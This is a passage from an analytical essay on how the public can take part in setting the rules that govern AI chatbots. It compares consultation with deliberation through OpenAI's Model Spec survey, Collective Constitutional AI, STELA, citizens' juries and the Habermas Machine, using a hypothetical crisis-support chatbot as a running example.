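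In a co-governed project, a board of users and staff might meet every month, with neither group able to change a rule unless the other agrees. The two groups would have to persuade each other, whereas in a consultation the staff could hear the users' input and then decide alone. But if the board deadlocked, the existing rule would stay in place, which would favor whoever preferred it.

### Arnstein's ladder and Habermas's test

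The distinction comes partly from Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and in 1969 described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs. She did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She illustrated her point with a French student poster that conjugated the verb "to participate" but ended with "they profit" instead of "they participate".

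The ladder measures power, and consultation is on the fourth rung because officials can listen carefully to people and still disregard what they say. The ladder is less useful for judging the quality of a discussion. Residents who control a programme and settle everything by a show of hands would be at the top, even if nobody ever gave a reason.

For Habermas, everyone affected by a norm must be able to accept it in a rational discussion about what to do. Anyone able to speak may join that discussion, question any claim, make new ones and express their needs, and nobody may use threats or rank to silence anyone else. People should change their minds only because someone has given them a better argument.

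No developer can meet this condition in full. A woman in crisis can't take part in a seminar, and the nine designers in the earlier example might still disagree about the three replies after a year of discussion. If everyone had to agree, one person could also keep the current rule in place by holding out.

The condition is still useful for filtering out some reasons. Suppose the developer's real reason for alerting relatives is that it makes a lawsuit less likely if a user dies. The designers could hardly offer that to a user as a reason for revealing her secret. A developer could realistically be tempted to act on such a reason, since the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). There is nothing wrong with having that goal, because a bankrupt developer can't help anyone, and stating it is better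 than hiding it. But designers who have to justify a rule to the people it affects will find it harder to base the rule on that goal alone.

### From town planning to AI

Researchers have applied Arnstein's ladder to AI. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) point out that the people an AI system affects are often not citizens of one place. They think giving these people real power is easier for a medical system with a limited range of users than for a public service, and hardest for a product used worldwide, such as ChatGPT.

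In a 2023 framework, Delgado and colleagues compared projects by why people take part, what is open to change, who is involved and what form their involvement takes. They also distinguished four modes of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. These range from a developer asking people for opinions about its design to a project that belongs to the people it affects. Most of the 80 projects they reviewed were consultative. Because those projects came from published research and the count is now three years old, it is better evidence of how the field began than of what companies do today.

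### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has asked the public about its models several times. *AI Risk Prioritization*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a June 2023 exercise in which a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what mattered most in making AI safe and could submit their own. OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results. The exercise therefore partly passed the second and third tests, although agreeing to respond did not commit OpenAI to changing anything.

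In February 2025 OpenAI said it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It attributed some changes in its Model Spec to these studies, but acknowledged that they did not yet reflect broad perspectives (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

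Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Each prompt came with four replies, three that OpenAI generated to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored the replies against ready-made rubrics and wrote rubrics of their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

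#### How OpenAI measured agreement

OpenAI checked whether these rankings fit the Spec by instructing a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking in the main analysis, to rank the same four replies by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with this model, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec Ranker, about 80 percent of the time.

OpenAI refers to pairwise preferences when it discusses the study's limits, which suggests that it compared the rankings pair by pair. Four replies make six pairs. If the ranker's order is A, B, C, D and a participant's is A, C, B, D, they disagree only about B and C, so they agree on 5 of 6 pairs, or 83 percent. An average of 80 percent would mean that a typical participant reversed slightly more than one of the six pairs. But someone who ranked the replies at random would agree on half the pairs on average. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance agreement, 80 percent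 becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is respectable but less impressive than 80 percent sounds.

Like an average score, this figure can hide a group that disagrees strongly. If 90 percent of participants agreed with the ranker on 85 percent of pairs and the other 10 percent agreed on only 35 percent, the average would still be 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80 percent. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for later research.

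Another difficulty is that participants were agreeing with a model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves a lot open, that a different model might rank the replies differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from what OpenAI wrote.

The breakdown by subject is more informative than the average. GPT-5 Thinking graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, and OpenAI calculated each section's agreement using only the most relevant conversations. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

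#### From rankings to rules

OpenAI had to infer what rules participants wanted from how they ranked four replies, and it tried two methods. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them.

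The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. For a support chatbot, that could be the most important finding in the dataset. But with enough participants, no researcher can read everything, and OpenAI admits that neither method is reliable. To know whether people supported a proposed rule, the company would have had to go back and ask them, which it did not do.

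OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as mass political manipulation. A proposal could either clarify the Spec within its existing principles or change a principle. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy, which contain the rules that users can't override.

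The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that individuals can't change. OpenAI has reason to limit that influence, because many of those rules exist to prevent serious harm and a survey of opinions about single replies is a poor basis for relaxing them. Even so, people had the most say over defaults that many of them could already switch off.

According to summaries of the results, OpenAI adopted one change and did not adopt two others. The earlier text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the new wording, which allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused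 because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content after all. Its chief executive defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Many survey participants had wanted this, but OpenAI already intended to allow it before the survey, so their preference may have made little difference.

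#### Consultation or deliberation?

By the four tests, the survey was a consultation. Participants gave OpenAI reasons, but OpenAI gave them none during the exercise. They had some influence over the standard because they could write their own rubrics, but they could not choose the prompts. OpenAI later published its reasons for refusing two proposals, which is more than many companies do. But participants had no set occasion to reply, and OpenAI's staff made the decisions.

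OpenAI uses the word "deliberation" for its internal review. Staff could hear the argument that tailored political messages might allow manipulation on a huge scale, and change their minds, while participants judged the messages one at a time without hearing it. Participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. OpenAI lists this among the study's limits and says better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate.

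### The October 2026 revision

The public's contribution to the five-value version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is harder to identify. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's own research aim of having models apply human values in unfamiliar situations, and mentions no survey or panel. Public comments may still have contributed. Earlier that year, OpenAI had said that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

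In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI released the new version and then asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it strikes. This question is broader than any in the 2025 survey because people can object to the values themselves, not just to particular replies. But OpenAI had already adopted the document when it asked, and the invitation does not oblige the company to answer.

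One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America reports a division of labour that gives users limited choice. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Users who think a boundary is in the wrong place can only ask for it to be changed.

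### Why deliberate?

Deliberation can improve the reasons on both sides. In the example of the sister, the designers knew that some users can't call for help, and the user knew what an unwanted call can do. Either could have filled in a form without learning what the other knew. They arrived at the idea of a contact chosen in advance by putting the two facts together.

OpenAI says its staff can often reach real consensus about the Spec, especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is the company's own assessment, and colleagues who chose the same employer probably agree about more than a psychiatrist and a bereaved father do. Still, if writing down the trade-offs helps experts who work together every day, seeing them would probably help users too.

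A second argument is about legitimacy. A user who argues against the rule and loses knows that the designers considered her objection and what they thought outweighed it. That gives her some reason to accept the rule even if she still thinks it mistaken. A survey result gives her less reason, because it tells her that 62 percent of people disagreed with her but not why. OpenAI also worries about legitimacy, and notes that people may find a process with many automated steps hard to understand.

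Deliberation should also help designers discover problems they have missed, though the case for this benefit is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose 5 percent of users live with somebody who would react violently to a call. A random panel of 24 users has a 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 percent chance of including at least one of them, whereas a random survey of 1,000 would include about 50. The panel's advantage is that somebody can ask follow-up questions, while a survey respondent who knows about the problem and ticks "strongly disagree" may have nowhere to explain it.

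### Why consult?

Surveys are much better than deliberative panels for finding out how common an opinion is. With a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error for an evenly split opinion is about 3 percentage points, while with 24 people it is about 20. If a panel of 24 divides 14 to 10 in favour of alerting relatives, the developer has learned almost nothing about which side most users are on.

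Consultation also takes less of each person's time. Suppose 1,000 people each spend half an hour on a survey, while a panel of 24 meets for two eight-hour days. The total time is similar, at 500 hours for the survey and 384 for the panel. But having all 1,000 people deliberate as the panel does would take 16,000 hours of their time, and the designers would have to attend. Short surveys also suit people who can't give up a weekend, including many who care for somebody at home.

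People who fill in a questionnaire alone also can't dominate or defer to one another. In a meeting with a psychiatrist, two engineers and three former patients, the patients may defer to the psychiatrist even about what it was like to receive a stock notice. Good facilitation and private ratings before the discussion can reduce this problem, but a company that runs a meeting badly may learn less than it would have from a questionnaire.

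The last argument is that consultation leaves the developer clearly responsible, because the developer alone makes the decision. If a board of users and staff approves the rule on alerting relatives and a call puts someone in danger, the developer could say that users chose the rule, and the users could say that they relied on the developer's figures.

However, this is an objection to sharing the decision, not to exchanging reasons. A developer can explain its thinking to an advisory jury, answer every objection and still take full responsibility for what it does. The arguments about cost and dominant speakers count against exchanging reasons, but they mostly concern how many people can take part at once. They don't show that a developer should choose one method for everything.

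It makes more sense to combine consultation and deliberation. The developer could survey users to find where many disagree with a rule, discuss those points with a smaller group that can question the designers, and then show the revised rule to a larger sample. The last step is cheap, and it was missing from OpenAI's study, whose participants never saw the rules inferred from their answers.

### Is participation worth its costs?

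The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that enthusiasts for participation underestimate its drawbacks. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he argues that participation takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. That justification could be coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared system of cooperation. He thinks AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses software was already coercive. Himmelreich favours a deliberative approach to governing AI, but he rejects the idea that more participation is always better.

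Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that involving everybody is neither practical nor desirable, so they would involve representative groups instead. But they argue that AI coerces people in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now use it and nobody can live a normal life without them. They also reject blaming harmful effects on society instead of the technology. When developers decide what counts as fair in a lending model, for example, their definition becomes part of how society treats borrowers.

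Their reply is persuasive for systems that people can't avoid. A loan applicant can't choose which model her bank uses, and she bears the result. The reply is less persuasive for a chatbot that she can close. The broad sense of coercion also covers a great deal, since nobody can live normally without electricity either. Maas and Moreno Inglés may not mind this, because many societies do put electricity under public control. But a developer can't use this broad sense of coercion to work out which of its hundred design decisions are worth a two-day meeting. The size of people's stakes is more helpful for that.

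### Participation for show

A harsher criticism is participation-washing, in which companies involve people only to make a finished decision look democratic. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite Birhane and colleagues, who compare the practice to how colonial rulers took over local institutions and used participation in government as a means of control. A company can also use people's input to make a more profitable product that does little for them.

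It is hard to prove that a company didn't mean to listen, because outsiders can't see its intentions. They can more easily check its conduct, including whether it let people reject the whole project. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that this option is often missing. For example, former patients might be allowed to choose the tone of a clinic's chatbot but not to ask whether the clinic should use one, because somebody has already decided that it will.

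Another difference is whether users' input changed anything. The number of adopted suggestions is a poor measure of this, because the developer may have already planned some of those changes. If it adopts six of ten suggestions but had already planned five of those six, users made a difference in one case. The developer could show which changes came from users by giving an outsider a list of its planned changes before consulting anyone, then publishing that list alongside the suggestions it adopted.

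OpenAI's survey does fairly well by this standard, though not perfectly. The company released the data, described proposals it had refused, and listed weaknesses that a public-relations exercise would have left out. But it chose the prompts, and it opened its report by saying that people largely agreed with the Spec, a conclusion that depends on its own ranker. Outsiders can at least use the released data to test that conclusion with a different ranker.

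### Who can withdraw the invitation?

Even a sincere developer may keep the power to stop listening. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare its position to that of a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may live well but have no guarantee of good treatment tomorrow, because it depends on one person's will. Political philosophers call this domination. A developer that can exclude participants at any moment, or decide for itself which suggestions are relevant, has as much power after consulting them as it had before.

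The comparison is exaggerated, as Maas and Moreno Inglés partly concede, but it points to a problem that good discussion does not fix. A developer might pass the first three tests this year, then cancel the panel next year under pressure from investors. Competition makes this more likely. Maas and Moreno Inglés borrow an argument about voluntary ethics guidelines that each company gains by leaving the effort to others, even though all would be better off if every company made it.

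Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth". The law would require an independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, to take part in the design, suggest whom to invite and check what the developer does with participants' views. The developer would have to disclose what participants said and how it used their input, and participants could contest its account. They don't think a law should list which groups to invite, because even two hospitals in one country may diagnose and treat patients differently. The EU's AI Act gives developers much more freedom, asking them to involve outside stakeholders only where relevant.

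This proposal would make the third test a duty rather than a courtesy. Users would still not make the decision, and the independent body would need protection from the developer, particularly if the developer paid it. Even a modest version would help with the support chatbot. The user whose sister got the call could find out whether the designers had considered her suggestion, and someone other than the designers would have checked whether they had.

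Maas and Moreno Inglés see law as only part of the problem. They also object to the concentration of money and computing power, citing a report that deals involving large technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI firms raised in 2023. They think people who own none of the data, chips or networks will always take part on terms set by others. They add that people discussing participation tend to forget the workers who mine the minerals for the hardware or label the training data.

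They suggest alternatives such as cooperatives owned by workers and users, and public ownership of digital assets at the local, regional, national or global level, as close to the people concerned as possible. They present these as ideas to explore and admit that nobody has a clear plan for achieving them. The boundaries of an AI system are also hard to define. A cooperative of former patients could own the support chatbot and write its rule on alerting relatives, but if it rented the underlying model, it would have little more say over that model's training than any other customer.

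## How should the deliberation be run?

The developer, a regulator or a cooperative of former patients could convene a panel to review the support chatbot's rubric. The organiser would have to decide what the panel discusses, who sits on it, what they hear and what happens to their verdict. Each choice can bias the result, even when the organiser means to be fair.

### Setting the agenda

In 2023, researchers in Australia asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject the technology altogether. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026) uses this jury to try out a framework for judging how rigorously organisers run such events.

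A panel that reviews a rubric needs narrower questions and some examples, and whoever picks the examples can leave out a problem without noticing. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found a simple way to reduce this risk. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from four groups with a history of marginalisation: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Each session discussed six to ten conversations between a user and a chatbot, chosen because they were neither clearly harmless nor clearly toxic. In the first session with each community, the moderator also asked what was missing from the examples, and the researchers used the answers to choose examples for the second.

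Members of the public wrote much of the agenda in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and insults. They also removed requests that a written constitution could not carry out, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

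A moderator who applied the same test to the support chatbot might delete the proposal to ask all new users, when they are not in crisis, whom to contact in an emergency. This proposal would require new software as well as a new rubric. It would be better to pass such proposals to someone who can act on them and tell the panel who that is.

The organiser's own assumptions are harder to correct. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the work of ten teams that OpenAI funded to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. For example, a patients' group running its own panel might start with a question that the developer would not have asked.

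### Choosing the members

Recruiting a balanced panel takes a lot of work, as two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 show. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports that 451 people applied for 36 places. The organisers matched the jurors to the census by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched them to a national survey on how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions, so that neither jury would start out unusually keen or hostile. They paid each juror £500 for five days. Even so, 32 of the 36 came through a job website, which people not looking for work would have had little reason to visit.

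A randomly selected panel for the support chatbot might not include anyone who has ever been suicidal, so the organiser should reserve seats for the people with the most at stake and fill them at random from a varied list of volunteers.

Bergman and colleagues gave each community its own sessions. In separate sessions, people may find it easier to describe prejudice because they don't have to explain it to a sceptical majority, but they don't hear from anyone outside their group. The organiser of the chatbot's panel could let former patients and relatives meet separately first, then bring them together.

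Screening can also exclude people whose views matter. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had no familiarity with generative AI because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter gave them more usable statements, but it left out people a chatbot might affect through a relative or a clinic. Those people may need an hour's introduction before they can take part.

### Information and witnesses

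The British jurors had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. They heard and could question expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. The jurors then voted on three imaginary systems in four settings.

| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
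|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors gave sensible reasons for treating the settings differently. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In hiring, an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time and help people spot bias. Doctors may see the matter differently. In a separate survey of 170 physicians, 88 percent preferred explainable AI, but they did not have to choose between explanations and accuracy.

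Holding two juries also let the researchers check how much the verdicts depended on who the jurors were. The votes were similar in three of the settings, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one.

The organisers still framed the choice in ways that could have affected the votes. For the medical settings, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who spoke as users of such systems rather than as people assessed by them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the difference between the settings. They also chose the accuracy figures to make the choice clear, though in practice a simple, explainable system is sometimes just as accurate.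 Language models can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any decision, so a jury today would also have to consider whether the explanation was true.

Overseers can spot a biased slide more easily than they can notice that a witness is missing. The organiser should therefore invite the same kinds of witness on every question and let the panel choose at least one witness itself.

Members also need evidence in a form they can use. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) arrange values in a circle to show which ones are likely to conflict, and divide each value, such as privacy, into criteria. They look for signs of these criteria in measurements, working practices and cues that people can see for themselves, then match ways of presenting this evidence to different groups. An engineer on the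 chatbot's panel might want a table of failure rates, while a bereaved father might learn more from reading ten complete conversations.

### Should engineers and ethicists have a vote?

The British juries excluded people who knew a lot about the topic but heard experts as witnesses. This seems right for the support chatbot too, because an engineer who explains how the reward model works already influences every member who believes her, and a vote would give her a second way to influence the decision.

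Witnesses usually give their evidence and leave, but in a deliberation the engineers who designed the system have to hear the replies. They should therefore stay for the discussion, answer questions as they come up, and say what would change their minds. An ethicist can also stay, as an analyst.

Counsellors who receive the chatbot's referrals are harder to assign a role, because they are both experts and affected people. They could have a few seats as affected people, while a psychiatrist with no connection to the service gives the clinical evidence.

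### Leading the discussion

Confident speakers can easily dominate a short meeting. Bergman and colleagues' sessions lasted 90 minutes and had five or six participants on average. If everyone had spoken equally and the moderator had said nothing, each person would have had about 16 minutes, or roughly two minutes per conversation. A professional moderator made sure people took turns. Participants rated each conversation alone before the session and again, anonymously, after discussing it. The British juries had five days and did much of their work in groups of three or six.

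Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by having an AI system mediate in writing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call their system the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the most promising. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
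3. The participants rank the drafts they receive, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the participants rank those.

A round takes about 15 minutes. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

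That is a modest lead over amateurs, who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The experiment didn't test professional mediators. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The evidence for the revision step is stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a separate test, participants ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their criticisms than when it hadn't.

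The system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Current models would probably write better statements, but that wouldn't answer the main criticisms. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that the machine gives too much weight to agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. Participants can't ask each other what they meant or hear how they came to their views. A language model also proposed the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

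*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2025 follow-up by the machine's developers, discusses how hard it is to achieve mass participation, political equality and meaningful discussion together. They think AI could help with all three but that important challenges remain. The chatbot's panel doesn't need mass participation, so it could use the machine for a smaller job. Members could write private comments after the first day, the machine could draft a statement from them overnight, and the panel could argue about the draft face to face the next morning. Shy members could then raise their points in writing, and the panel would still talk in person.

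### From comments to rules

Somebody has to turn what participants say into rules. In *STELA*, two researchers did this. For example, when a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They combined similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said, but the participants never saw or voted on them. Bergman and colleagues accept that the process was therefore neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory.

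The communities' rules differed from the ones developers were using at the time. About 21 percent of them concerned impartiality, compared with none of the early rules for Claude and Llama 2 and 4 percent of those for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Rules against harm made up only 11 percent of the communities' set, compared with 30 to 73 percent of the developers', even though the researchers had chosen the conversations to bring out harmful speech. But these percentages show only how often a subject came up, and a single rule against threats may matter more than five about balance. Developers have also replaced or expanded those early rules since.

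One participant objected to a reply that a rule against insults would not have caught. A software engineer from rural Southeast Asia had asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot told him that after five years in industry he was "no longer considered underprivileged". The participant said that the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and sent him to someone who could.

#### What Collective Constitutional AI changed

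Huang and colleagues used votes to choose among statements. Their software sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, A and B, and gave each statement a score:

consensus = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

"Collective Constitutional AI" set the pass mark at about 0.72 to get as many ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution had. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 99 percent of A and 70 percent of B agree with a statement, 89 percent of voters support it, but it scores 0.69 (0.99 × 0.70) and fails. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86) and passes, although fewer people agree with it overall.

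*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this, because the larger group can't get its way without substantial support from the smaller one. But it doesn't protect a minority whose members are scattered across both groups. If a call to their relatives would endanger 5 percent of each group, those people's opposition would barely affect the score.

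The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two did about equally well at mathematics and language, and people who talked to both found them similarly helpful and harmless. When someone asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model seems to have refused more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage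 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum.

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still shows that a developer can train a working model on rules from the public. It provides weaker evidence that the model followed those rules, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, and the support chatbot's hardest cases involve such conflicts.

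### Combining public judgement with expert reflection

Some philosophers want experts to examine the public's views before anyone acts on them. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) call such methods hybrid because they combine those views with ethical principles.

#### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) adapt reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person using this method adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public, through surveys and citizens' juries.

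Experts first screen these judgements for unreliability. Suppose 70 percent of users say the support chatbot should "call for help" when someone is at risk, but only 45 percent agree when the same action is described as "tell her family without permission". The wording has affected the answers, so neither figure is a safe basis for a rule.

Policymakers then compare what remains with the main ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the Moral Machine, an online study of whom self-driving cars should spare in unavoidable crashes. Participants preferred to save more people rather than fewer, and women rather than men. Utilitarianism supports saving more people, and so does contractualism, which bases the decision on what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. A strict Kantian view might instead give everyone an equal chance of being spared.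 None of the three supports favouring women, so policymakers should ignore that preference.

Here the experts are explicitly allowed to veto a preference that most reasonable theories reject, and they also decide which theories are reasonable. If they added a second theory that gave everyone an equal chance, the theories would be tied on whether to save the greater number. The public has the most influence where the theories disagree, but Savulescu and colleagues offer no ready method for handling a widespread view that some theories support and others oppose. Alerting relatives without consent is probably such a case.

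The method preserves people's reasons better than a simple vote would. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums, whose results are often too coarse to show why people voted as they did.

#### Value sensitive design

Umbrello and van de Poel adapt value sensitive design, a way of building human values into technology, and divide the work into four stages. For the support chatbot, designers would study where people use it and whom it affects, list the values at stake, turn each into requirements, and then test prototypes. They would keep testing after release and return to an earlier stage if something went wrong.

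The values come from three sources: goals the system should promote, such as the United Nations' development goals; limits it should respect, such as human autonomy; and concerns specific to the setting. Stakeholders mainly contribute the specific concerns and help shape how designers interpret the goals and limits. For example, former patients could argue about what autonomy means for a patient at three in the morning, but they would find it harder to remove autonomy from the list.

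The experts' veto is less visible in this method because they exercise it while translating values into requirements. An engineer might turn users' request for privacy into a requirement to encrypt messages, when the users wanted nobody to call their mothers. The organiser can guard against this by showing the requirements to the people who stated the values.

#### Filtering moral intuitions

Cecchini and colleagues begin with moral intuitions, which they define as quick, automatic moral judgements that people hold with confidence. Researchers collect them in experiments designed to reduce bias, for example by drawing people's attention to how a question is framed. Ethicists and psychologists then work out the reasons behind the intuitions.

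Some conflicts will remain. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if the two sides hold opposing but cooperative views of how to use the system, neither view results from bias, and both sides have compelling reasons. They leave such conflicts to public discussion and politics. Experts don't have the final say on these conflicts, but they decide which ones qualify. If they classify a former patient's distrust of hospitals as a bias, her view may never reach public discussion.

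Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge the objection that having experts set aside prejudiced judgements is circular, since the experts need moral assumptions to decide what counts as prejudice. They reply that a liberal democracy cannot avoid some basic assumptions, such as respect for human dignity. This reply works for racism, but it is less convincing for distrust of hospitals, which may rest on experience. The people whose judgements the experts set aside should at least learn why and have a chance to answer.

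### What the designers owe in reply

Even a sympathetic organiser may want some power to overrule a panel. Bergman and colleagues asked experts to check the participating communities' rules against legal standards and human rights principles, and the experts found some tensions. The researchers conclude that deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary corrective. But they kept the experts' changes out of the published ruleset, so readers can see what came from the participants.

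A developer should do the same. It can publish the panel's text beside its own amended version and give a reason for every difference. It should also say before the panel meets which protections it will not let the panel remove, because a veto announced only after an unwelcome vote looks like an excuse. Once the developer has published its reasons, the panel needs a fixed period to reply, since the developer may have misunderstood a proposal or rejected it on a mistaken assumption.

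### Does discussion drive people apart?

People who already lean the same way may give one another new reasons to take a more extreme view. Tessler and colleagues note that research has found some citizens' assemblies make opinions more alike and others make them more polarised. In their own experiments, groups became less divided after using an AI mediator, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

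Less division isn't always an improvement, because people can converge on a mistake. Support for the majority's position tended to grow during the mediated discussions. Private votes before and after the discussion show how far members have moved, but not whether the evidence moved them. Running two panels with the same witnesses is a better way to check. If one panel moves sharply towards alerting relatives and the other sharply away, the personalities in the room probably mattered more than the evidence.

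### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that when a government asks the public to accept a panel's conclusion, it asks them to defer blindly, which is incompatible with governing themselves. The panel's members change their minds because of what they hear, but everyone else has heard none of it and can't tell whether they would have changed their minds too. The objection becomes stronger as the deliberation improves, because a panel that learns a lot will probably end up further from public opinion.

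Suppose a panel starts 14 to 10 in favour of a rule and ends 18 to 6 against it, so at least eight members have changed their minds. If a user who supports the rule had been on the panel, she might have changed her mind too, or she might have remained in favour. She can't work out which from knowing that the panel matched the population by age and gender.

One reply is that people often defer to others, such as juries in criminal trials. But a trial jury mostly decides what happened, while the chatbot's panel also weighs privacy against safety, and users have less reason to trust strangers with that. Another reply is that the users of a private company's chatbot already defer blindly to its engineers. They do, so the panel is an improvement, but the developer still couldn't claim that its users had chosen the rule.

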